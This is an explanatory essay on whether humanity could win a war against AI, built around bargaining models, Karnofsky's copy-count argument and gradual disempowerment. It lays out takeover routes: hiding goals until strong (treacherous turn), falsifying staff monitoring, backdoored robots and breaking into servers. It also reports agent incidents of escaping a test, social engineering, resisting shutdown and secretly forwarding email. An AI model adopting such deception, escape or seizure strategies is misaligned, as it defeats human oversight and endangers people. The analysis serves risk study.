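# Whether Humans Would Win a War Against Machines

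## What would a war between humans and machines be?

A war between humans and machines is a hypothetical conflict in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems outside human control fight humanity, or a large part of it. Films such as *The Terminator* popularized the idea, but the worry behind it is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised the possibility of people losing control of the machines they built. Philosophers and scholars of international relations have recently begun to ask when such a conflict would turn violent and who would win.

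The opponents in such a war would be AI agents, which act on their own, through software tools or machines, to reach a goal. Most of the concern is about misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what its makers or users intend. The danger from a misaligned AI depends on how capable it is and how much of society's work people have already handed to machines, so a good answer about one kind of AI can be quite wrong about another.

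### Three different conflicts

Much of the writing about AI and war concerns humans who use AI weapons against other humans. These include autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Fighters in Libya and Ukraine have reportedly used such weapons, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A human government or militia still gives the orders and takes the gains in such a war, however much of the killing it leaves to software, so the outcome would not show whether humanity could beat machines.

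Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, make the same distinction for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. In "ASI-enabled warfare", a state uses an ASI to fight for global domination. In "ASI-directed warfare", the ASI fights for domination on its own behalf, so only this kind sets humans against machines.

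A war between countries could become a war between humans and machines. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Science Focus that some Chinese scholars have imagined a "singularity on the battlefield", the point at which AI makes decisions faster than people can understand them, so commanders have to leave the decisions to the AI. An army that reached this point might still believe it was fighting another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly warns that while the United States and China compete, each fearing that the other will overtake it, both could lose control of AI altogether.

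If machines fight on their own behalf, how powerful they are matters most. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human labour across most of the economy. Its abilities would be roughly those of people, and either side could plausibly lose a war between them. A superintelligence, however, might be as far ahead of humans "as we are of frogs or fieldmice", Rendall and colleagues write.

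Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that many now expect AGI within a decade. The time between AGI and superintelligence may be short, because an AGI could help design better AI, which could in turn help design even better AI. Some philosophers doubt that this loop would run far. If it did, any chance humans had against AGI would last only for a while.

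### Who counts as a party to the war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives the most careful account of the human-level case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have human-level power.

Conflicting goals could arise without anyone wanting them. Companies have a commercial reason to build AI that pursues goals, because it can do more of the work they want to sell. But developers instill those goals indirectly, by rewarding some results over others in training, and the reward may only roughly match what they want. Even a goal that matches their wishes during training may produce different results in a new setting. Goldstein gives the early example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft trained to be sociable but that soon produced racist and sexist tweets. He also relies on instrumental convergence,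 the argument that power, resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so systems with harmless-looking goals could end up competing with people for these things.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to predict what others will decide and use those predictions in one's own plans. Goldstein divides it into planning, understanding what other agents believe and want, understanding one's own situation, and deception. An AI agent would be reasoning strategically in his sense if it waited until the night shift to copy a file because fewer people would be watching, whereas copying the file without permission would not alone show strategy.

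The condition of human-level power excludes AI systems much weaker than humans, which would pose little risk, and dramatically stronger ones. Goldstein argues that no theory of strategy is needed to explain a conflict with the stronger systems, just as none is needed to understand people who step on ant-hills. This leaves a wide middle range of AI that could carry out cyberattacks, chemical or biological terrorism and drone attacks, but would still suffer losses in fighting humans. Those losses matter because Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, in which both sides usually do better to settle than to fight.

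One AI with the abilities of one person could not compete with a state. For a war, Goldstein requires that AI systems decide and act together well enough to compete with states, so much of their power would have to come from numbers and coordination.

He deliberately defines war broadly, as "any large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". This doesn't require armies, borders or a declaration, so a guerrilla campaign inside one country could qualify. The AI side could be a swarm of identical agents, a union, corporation or government of different AI systems, or a single superintelligent agent. The single superintelligence fits awkwardly with his limit on power, and probably belongs in his model only while its lead is small enough that humans could still inflict serious losses on it.

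The definition is broad, but it leaves out some ways AI could ruin humanity. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence need not be hostile to do harm, and they quote Stephen Hawking's analogy of engineers who flood an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam. People might die this way without a war, unless they noticed in time and fought back. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) criticizes thinkers on AI risk for focusing on such unintended effects and neglecting a plainer danger, that an AGI could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Goldstein's definition fits Totschnig's scenario best.

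### What an AI system physically is

The AI side of such a war would have no body in the usual sense. The core of a modern AI system is a model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a network of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful results. Training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings full of computers, with their own power supply and cooling. Communication networks connect the data centres to one another and to the rest of the world.

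Anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them like any other file. An operator runs the model by loading a copy onto suitable chips, and many copies can run at the same time on different sets of chips. Additional software turns a running copy into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line. An agent may also reach cyber-physical systems through a network. These are machines and plants run by software, such as drones, cars, factories and power grids.

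Destroying one computer stops the copies of an AI model running on it but leaves the model intact, as long as its file survives somewhere else along with chips that can run it. The file does nothing unless it is running, and every running copy needs chips and electricity. Making more chips is slow and expensive, unlike copying the file. Goldstein adds that weapons that work against one side may not work against the other, because humans are made of carbon and AI of silicon. Biological and chemical weapons, for example, may have no effect on an AI system.

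An incident in July 2026 suggests what many AI agents running at once can look like. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was putting agents through a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Người Đô Thị's *Rogue AI 2026*, a Vietnamese abridgement of a Financial Times investigation, describes more than 1,000 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files at the height of the activity. OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but they shared their findings, and some continued where others had left off. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI able to copy itself could come to outnumber people, although the supply of chips would limit the number of copies at any given moment.

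### Whether such an opponent exists yet

No published evidence suggests that any existing AI system meets all three of Goldstein's conditions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI systems do not yet have the capabilities needed for a loss of control, although some already use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain situations. That judgement rests on evidence from before the July incident, so the three conditions are worth checking against what has happened since.

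The agents' goals conflicted with OpenAI's only in a narrow sense. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, but according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, it described their actions in its technical report as "unintended" and a by-product of attempts to solve the test. Nothing in that account suggests a lasting aim opposed to humanity. The evidence for strategic reasoning is stronger. OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 actions in which models from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic used social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access.

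Today's systems fall furthest short in power. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, which is serious for a company but far from competing with a state. In a more recent disclosure, on 18 November 2026, OpenAI said an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them.

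Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, nevertheless told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. His view conflicts less with the Singapore Consensus than it seems to, because the two define loss of control differently. Russell counts any event in which AI systems operate outside human control in ways that nobody intended. The Singapore Consensus reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI regained control.

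The press often calls an AI system responsible for such an event a rogue AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word describes software as if it were human and hides the important issues. The objection is fair if "rogue" suggests spite or rebellion. It weakens Goldstein's argument less, because his conditions concern goals, planning and power, and an AI could meet them without malice. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI can pursue complex strategies, and so pose a threat, whether or not it is conscious.

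The answer may not stay the same for long. In a preliminary report that the United Nations (2026) released in July, a scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Rudaw, the panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

### What it would mean to win

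People who argue about who would win such a war often mean different things by winning. For humans, winning could mean stopping the AI by shutting it down, destroying it or bringing it back under control. It could mean avoiding disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. Or it could mean only that the species survives.

These outcomes don't always occur together. Humans could stop an AI with measures that killed much of the population. They could also keep control of the future without stopping the AI, if the two sides reached a lasting settlement.

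*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which some humans survive a global war but live under AI control. A group of AGI systems originally meant to run companies has become an oligarchy, and the humans who accept its rule fight those who reject it. A large portion of humanity dies in battle, and the side loyal to the oligarchy wins with the help of AGI. The survivors' lives are pleasant and entertaining, and many of them fall in love with AI systems whose job is to placate them.

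Humanity survives in this outcome but completely loses control, so whether it won depends on which of the two is the measure. The AI is still running, and the humans who fought for the oligarchy might even think they won.

In the scenario, the oligarchy then quietly builds a fleet of robots and a self-contained economy. This makes it self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiply without humans. It then begins to use living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. The survivors do not see this coming because they no longer have the power to investigate security matters. The story is invented and gives no reason to think such a future is likely, but it does show that people who survive the fighting may still be killed later if they have lost control.

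The choice of measure also affects how much an argument proves. Killing every human would be far harder than taking power from them, so proof that AI could not cause extinction would not show that humans would keep control of their future.

### Two opposite intuitions

When Science Focus asked Scharre about humanity's chances if an AI did declare war, he laughed and replied, "I mean, could chimpanzees win a war against humans?" He added that the best human chess players can no longer compete with the best programs. The chimpanzee comparison rests on the idea that a large enough advantage in intelligence outweighs everything else. Chimpanzees are strong, but they now live where people leave them room. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

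The comparison is most persuasive for superintelligence. It gives little guidance about AGI, whose abilities would by definition be close to those of people.

The opposite intuition is that machines still need people. Humans build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, whereas humans never depended on chimpanzees to grow their food. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) lends this view some indirect support by arguing that commercial AI succeeds because it operates under favourable institutional conditions, which war may not offer. The paper is about armies that automate their work, not AI fighting for itself, but an AI at war with humanity would also have to cope with disorder, without the willing help of the people who used to maintain it.

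How much an AI's need for human labour would protect people depends on how long that need lasts. The AI might get this labour by paying, persuading or threatening people, and it would need less of it as robots took over more of the work. In the invented scenario, the AGI oligarchy kept its human subjects alive and entertained while they were useful, and began to kill them once the robots could run the economy.

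## Would a conflict lead to war at all?

Two sides can want incompatible things for decades without fighting. War kills people and destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both usually gain by settling first. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's, even if it is strong enough to fight. Goldstein still considers a war between humans and AGI fairly likely, because the conditions that usually help human enemies reach a settlement may be missing.

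### The bargaining model of war

His argument uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides disagree about how to divide a prize worth 1, which could stand for resources or political power. They can agree on a division or fight for the whole prize. The AI's chance of victory is p, and cA and cH are the costs of war to the AI and to humans, measured as fractions of the prize.

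On average the AI gets p − cA from fighting, so it should accept any share at least that large. Humans get 1 − p − cH on average, which is their probability of winning, 1 − p, minus their losses from fighting, cH. They should therefore let the AI have any share up to p + cH.

Suppose p = 0.4, cA = 0.1 and cH = 0.2. The AI expects 0.3 from a war and humans expect 0.4, so both prefer peace if the AI gets between 0.3 and 0.6. If they settle on 0.45 for the AI, each side gets 0.15 more than it would expect from fighting. The range of possible deals is 0.3 wide, which is the sum of the two costs. The width equals that sum whatever the value of p, so both sides will always prefer some deal to war as long as war has a cost, and a more destructive war widens the range.

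Goldstein uses a simpler version, in which war destroys a share d of the prize whoever wins. With p = 0.4 and d = 0.3, the AI expects 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 from war and humans expect 0.42, so both would accept any deal that gives the AI between 0.28 and 0.58 of the prize. He assumes both sides act rationally because he wants to know whether war could happen even if neither side blundered. War could still happen if they disagreed about the odds or couldn't trust each other to keep a deal.

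### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose the costs are the same, but the AI believes its chance of victory is 0.8 while humans believe it is 0.3. The AI expects 0.7 from a war and demands at least that much. Humans will concede at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. No division satisfies both, so they fight.

The two sides could disagree about the AI's chances of winning and still find a deal. A deal becomes impossible only when the AI's estimate of those chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the two sides' total losses from fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.5 and the losses total 0.3, so no deal is possible. If the estimates had differed by 0.2, a deal would have been possible.

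Goldstein expects the odds of winning such a war to be unusually hard to estimate. Developers measure AI with tests, but nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and the fighting might be over information or control of the internet instead of territory. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar problem for rival states, which can count each other's planes and missiles but not each other's AI capabilities. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems.

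Goldstein admits that uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, since both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AI and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and each side can gain by bluffing about its strength. Humans may also be overconfident. People who assume that AI will always be docile would put its chance of victory at zero, and in the example they would concede no more than 0.2. They might not even see AI as something they could bargain with.

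An AI that knew its own strength could try to correct the humans' estimate by showing what it could do. But if its strength lay in hacking, a demonstration might help humans find and fix the weakness it had used. In that case, the AI would have to choose between being underestimated and giving up some of its advantage.

### When one side is growing stronger

Humans might also refuse a deal because they expect the odds to get worse. Suppose the AI's chance of victory is 0.3 today but will be 0.9 in a few years, and each side's losses from fighting stay the same. If humans fight now, they expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If they wait, the AI will expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and won't accept less. That leaves humans at most 0.2, so they do better by fighting now.

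The AI would gladly promise humans more, because it expects only 0.2 from a war today and would do far better under a permanent agreement to split the prize equally. But nobody could hold the AI to that agreement once its chance of victory reached 0.9. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it.

The example assumes that anything the AI concedes today is small compared with what is at stake later. If the shift were slow, the AI could give humans more in the meantime to make up for their smaller share later. But even if humans had the whole prize until the shift, peace would be as good for them as war only if that period made up at least three-eighths of the total value at stake (0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5). Sudden shifts are therefore more dangerous than slow ones, and Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon with a similar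 conclusion.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to become stronger, possibly very fast. More data and computing power make AI models predictably better, some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and AI may increasingly help to improve AI. He compares the danger with past preventive wars and attacks, in which a state struck a rival before the rival could overtake it. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars think Germany fought in 1914 partly to stop the growth of Russian power.

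The side that is growing stronger may also want to attack first. If the AI predicts that humans will attack before it gets any stronger, it loses the benefit of waiting. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma. Humans fear that the AI will gain the advantage, and the AI expects them to try to shut it down, so both may have an incentive to attack first even if they would prefer to cooperate.

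The issues that humans and AI would most want to bargain over could make this worse. Humans might want an off-switch, and the AI might want the right to improve itself. A deal on either would change who was likely to win a later war. Goldstein compares this with the dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, when whoever held the high ground would have a decisive military advantage. Compromise doesn't help much in such cases, because even a limited right to self-improvement gives the AI some extra power.

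It is less clear that humans would launch a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme at present, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. The same complacency could protect an AI from attack. Humans would have to attack something that had not yet harmed them and that many companies were probably making money from.

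### Why an AI might wait

An AI that expects to grow stronger has a good reason to avoid an early war. In the example, it expects 0.2 from fighting now and at least 0.8 after the shift. Its best plan is to avoid alarming humans until then.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion without numbers. They argue that it would be rational for an AI weaker than humans to hide its goals and pretend to share theirs until it could win, and then turn on them, which AI researchers call the "treacherous turn". If the AI were useful but too weak to take over, both sides could benefit from a deal, but it would probably last only until the AI no longer needed it.

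This kind of patience would also give humans less reason to start a preventive war. In the example, humans attack because they know that the AI's chance of victory will rise to 0.9 and that it will use this advantage against them. If the AI seemed friendly, they might welcome its growing abilities and pay to increase them.

Waiting is risky for the AI too, because developers regularly replace old models with new ones. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI facing replacement might act early even if it weren't sure of success. If replacement would leave the AI with nothing, it should wait only when its chance of lasting until the shift is more than one in four, since 0.25 × 0.8 equals the 0.2 it expects from fighting today. An AI that expected its successor to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

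An early attempt would probably be better for humans than a later one, because the AI would still be weak. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could pretend they are about to replace a model to see whether it reveals hostile goals. They warn that anyone who tries this should be extremely careful and keep the model isolated from the outside world.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause of war, missing focal points, concerns how a war would escalate more than how it would start. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between a more limited war and total war, meaning an attempt to incapacitate the other side completely. Each cell below lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

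| | Humans choose total war | Humans choose limited war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chooses total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| AI chooses limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if they both hold back. But a side that holds back alone gets nothing, so with these payoffs a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often form this expectation without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they rely on focal points, which are limits that stand out to everyone, such as a coastline, a national border or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits work best when they apply to both sides. For example, each country has a reason to spare the other's cities because its own could be attacked in return.

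If AI systems spared human civilians and cities, humans might have no AI equivalents to spare in return. The AI systems' data centres may be in human cities, so even a careful attack on the machines could kill many people. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons might also matter little for software running in many places at once.

Goldstein makes a good case that such a war would be hard to limit, but this doesn't show that it would be more likely to begin. In the bargaining model, the more damage each side expects from a war, the more deals it will accept instead. If both sides expected a total war, they should try harder to avoid one.

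### Goldstein's remedies

Most of Goldstein's proposals address one of the three causes. Humans could reduce disagreement about the odds by better measuring the AI abilities that matter in war, studying how models reach their decisions, and running war games. They could avoid sudden power shifts by limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems.

His proposals for creating focal points are stranger. One comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that nuclear powers publish "price lists" for acts of war. Humans could match each of their cities to a cluster of computers, so that an AI would know what it would lose by attacking the city. Another is to give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might centre on its borders instead of spreading everywhere.

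Goldstein also wants to make peace more valuable. AI systems with property and contract rights could trade with people, and they would lose that trade in a war. He also suggests giving them a role in democratic politics, because democracies have very rarely fought each other. That evidence comes entirely from human states, so applying it to AI citizens is a guess.

Some of these remedies work against others. Property, territory and political rights give an AI more to lose from a war, but also more resources to fight one. A limit on AI's growth doesn't have this problem, but humans would need to impose it early. Once an AI was strong enough to bargain, the limit would require a deal about future power, which Goldstein considers especially hard to reach.

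### If the AI is far stronger

The argument so far applies to AI with roughly human-level power. For a superintelligence, p might be 0.99 and cA 0.01, so it would accept no less than 0.98 of the prize, leaving humans at most 0.02. The model still predicts peace, but on terms close to defeat for humans. If humans needed more than 2% of the resources to survive, they would have little reason to accept. The AI would have little reason to offer even that much, since it would lose almost nothing by fighting. This is why Goldstein leaves such systems out of his analysis.

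Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that negotiation relies on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that the other could destroy it. The arrangement fails if one of them finds a way to destroy the other with near certainty. Bengio and colleagues think an invasive species is a better analogy for AI than the more hopeful one of a predator, which can't live without its prey. Companies design AI to do what humans do now, and native species often fare badly against a stronger competitor for the same niche.

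Fearon himself is sceptical about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him asking how anyone can "constructively define" something people cannot currently conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) accepts that superintelligence may be possible but disputes that it would destroy humanity. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. If governments can still punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc.

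Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish. If it has rivals of similar strength, people can move some of their production to an AI that takes less, which gives each AI a reason not to take everything. If it has no rivals, it controls the whole human economy and behaves like an autocrat who taxes his subjects instead of robbing them, because ruined subjects produce little to tax.

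This last result depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose it could steal 100 tonnes of zinc this year but only 20 tonnes in each later year, because people would produce much less. Alternatively, it could take 50 tonnes every year as a tax. Under Thompson's formula, the AI chooses the tax if it values next year's zinc at 62.5% or more of this year's. That threshold is the 50 tonnes it gives up now by not stealing, divided by the 80 tonnes by which theft would reduce the most it could take in a later year (from 100 to 20). Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that designing AI to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire.

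Even an AI with only one chance to steal can't take zinc that nobody has produced yet. If people produced only enough to live on, a moderately patient AI would do better to pay them in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't escape to a rival, and the AI doesn't care about the future.

Thompson's argument works best for an AI that still needs human labour. He answers that even an AI better than people at everything might leave mundane work to them, because its computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. This gives the AI a reason to trade, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The AI might gain more by using their land and energy to run robots. Thompson suggests that humans could bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does, but it is hard to see what they could offer an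 AI that needed nothing from them.

The model also leaves out the option of removing humans because they are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI determined to preserve itself might end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never shut it off. A patient AI could find this more attractive, since the longer it expects to exist, the more it has to lose from a lasting threat.

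Even if Thompson is right, people might gain little from being spared. He accepts that the AI might enslave them, but argues that it would still provide food, health care and education if doing so made them more productive.

### Losing control without a battle

Humans could also lose control without anyone starting a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers could cause this, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. In this scenario, the AI's hostility matters less than how much work people have handed over to it.

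Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people mainly because they need them, though voting, strikes and boycotts also play a part. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could thrive while people did badly.

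Competition would push companies and countries in this direction. A company that had humans check every decision would be slower than one that trusted its AI, and a country that relied on human soldiers might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely political effect to that of oil revenue. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

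The change would matter especially in the armed forces and police. Governments today have to avoid angering soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or let a government fall, but machines might do neither. Better surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they became a serious threat.

In the bargaining model, all this would make the machines more likely to win and a war more harmful to humans. Yet people might never face a clear choice between a deal and a fight, because they would give machines this power themselves, through steps that each seemed worthwhile at the time.

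At first, people might live fairly comfortably on investments or government payments while losing their influence over what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

One objection is that people would notice they were losing power and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a loss of power in one area would make it harder to resist in others. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If the government taxed those companies to support the people they had replaced, those people would depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes. Resistance would therefore be difficult, but it could still succeed,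 because voters who lost their jobs would keep their votes for some time.

Another objection is that earlier machines also replaced workers, who then found other work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI might eventually do almost any mental work better than a person, including in any new jobs. This depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that AI progresses without interruption while humans are gradually disempowered. If progress stalled for a decade or two while people were still needed for important work, they would have time to change the rules.

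A few people might instead keep control. The owners of AI companies, or the leaders of a government with an automated army, could become extremely powerful while everyone else lost influence. That would be a disaster for most people, but humans would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners could keep real control, because AI would do too much work, too quickly, for anyone to supervise it closely. This is a prediction about future systems, and the stable labour share they cite is not evidence that the broader process had already begun.

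A gradual loss of control could still end in violence. People who recognised it halfway through would, like Goldstein's declining power, have a better chance of winning if they fought sooner rather than later. But they might have to fight their own government's machines, while many of their neighbours were still living well under the system they wanted to overthrow.

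## What advantages would machines have?

In the bargaining model, both sides had to guess the AI's chance of victory. Some advantages that could raise that chance require no weapons or bodies. People can pass on a skill only by teaching it, which may take years, whereas every copy of a trained model starts with all the skills of the original. Copies don't sleep, and they write far faster than people. To win, an AI of roughly human skill would depend mostly on numbers and speed, while a superintelligence would depend on being cleverer than anyone who tried to stop it.

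### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known case that AI could win without superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI could defeat humanity by killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity. He assumes that they cooperate to do so and have roughly human abilities in research and planning. They have no bodies, but each can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He compares them to a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying quickly, who try to bring down our civilisation. They would be dangerous even though they could reach us only through the internet.

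His argument starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can therefore run an enormous number of copies. The copies can earn money from skilled work, such as software engineering or financial trading, to buy more chips. Some can also look for ways to run on less computing power, so that the same chips support more copies. At some point they need a place where people can't switch them off. From there they gather weapons, human allies and access to other people's computers until they can overpower everyone else.

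### How many copies?

Karnofsky estimates the size of the first population with a simple division:

copies = training compute / (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain as one guide to how much computing power a human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and that running each copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The computing power used to train the AI could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

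The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Training compute (operations) | Compute per copy per second | Copies for one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | about 3.2 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | about 16,000 |

Karnofsky says he assumes that running each copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times her central estimate of the computing power available in 2036, when he imagines the AI arriving. The third row uses her central estimate for both and gives a hundredth as many copies. Karnofsky nevertheless thinks her central assumptions would strengthen his case. They imply that human-level AI would probably take more than 10³⁰ operations to train, and so would arrive later, when developers had more computing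 power.

His reply shows that the harder the AI is to create, the more copies its developer can run afterwards. If human-level AI turned out to be easy to train, the first population would be much smaller.

The highest published estimates of the training compute of existing models are about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. That would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. Today's models can't do everything a remote worker can, so these copies would not be equivalent to the workers he imagines. But if the first human-level AI needed no more training compute than today's models, it would start with about as many copies as a large technology company has employees, far fewer than the population of a large nation.

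Even then, there could be more than 160,000 copies. A training run that lasts three months uses its chips for only a quarter of a year, so the same chips could run four times as many copies at once. The developer and its competitors would probably own other chips too. The formula is also a better measure of total work than of the number of copies, because a developer might use the same computing power to run half as many copies at twice the speed.

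If the first population were small, much would depend on how fast it grew. Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. These self-reports, which came partly from informal polls, are hard to reconcile with the much smaller rise in the pace of progress.

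Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration. People also still direct the research at Anthropic and decide how many copies of its AI systems to run, whereas Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems that make those decisions themselves.

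### Where the machines would base themselves

Most of the world's AI chips are in a limited number of places, and Karnofsky accepts that humans could attack those places or shut them down if they saw a rebellion coming. He therefore expects the AI systems to behave well most of the time while they look for a "headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories.

Copies of an AI might recruit people to rent servers and buy land for them, using money, deception, blackmail or a promise of good treatment after the AI wins. The headquarters would then officially belong to humans, and the authorities might not notice anything odd. Or the copies could stay in the data centre of the company that runs them and falsify what its staff see, so that the copies seem to be doing their usual work. AI systems that already operated large numbers of military drones might instead defend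 a territory, or offer to help a government in return for protection.

A headquarters could then buy more computing power and build more factories. It might sell robots with hidden back doors that let the AI take control of them later. Karnofsky thinks the headquarters could become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. When it attacked, AI systems elsewhere would help it, and humans would get little use out of their own servers and robots.

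Keeping the number of AI systems low might not prevent this. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". There would be plenty of computing power that no AI was using, so a single AI that broke into enough servers could start to multiply.

A large headquarters, however, would be hard to keep secret. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for ten of Karnofsky's copies. His 300 million copies would need about 30 million such chips. At roughly a kilowatt each, these would use 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, but nobody could hide a site anywhere near that size. Most of the copies would have to stay in data centres that people own and can enter. But a group of 160,000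 copies would need only about 16,000 chips and 16 megawatts, which an ordinary-looking company could rent.

### Breaking into computers

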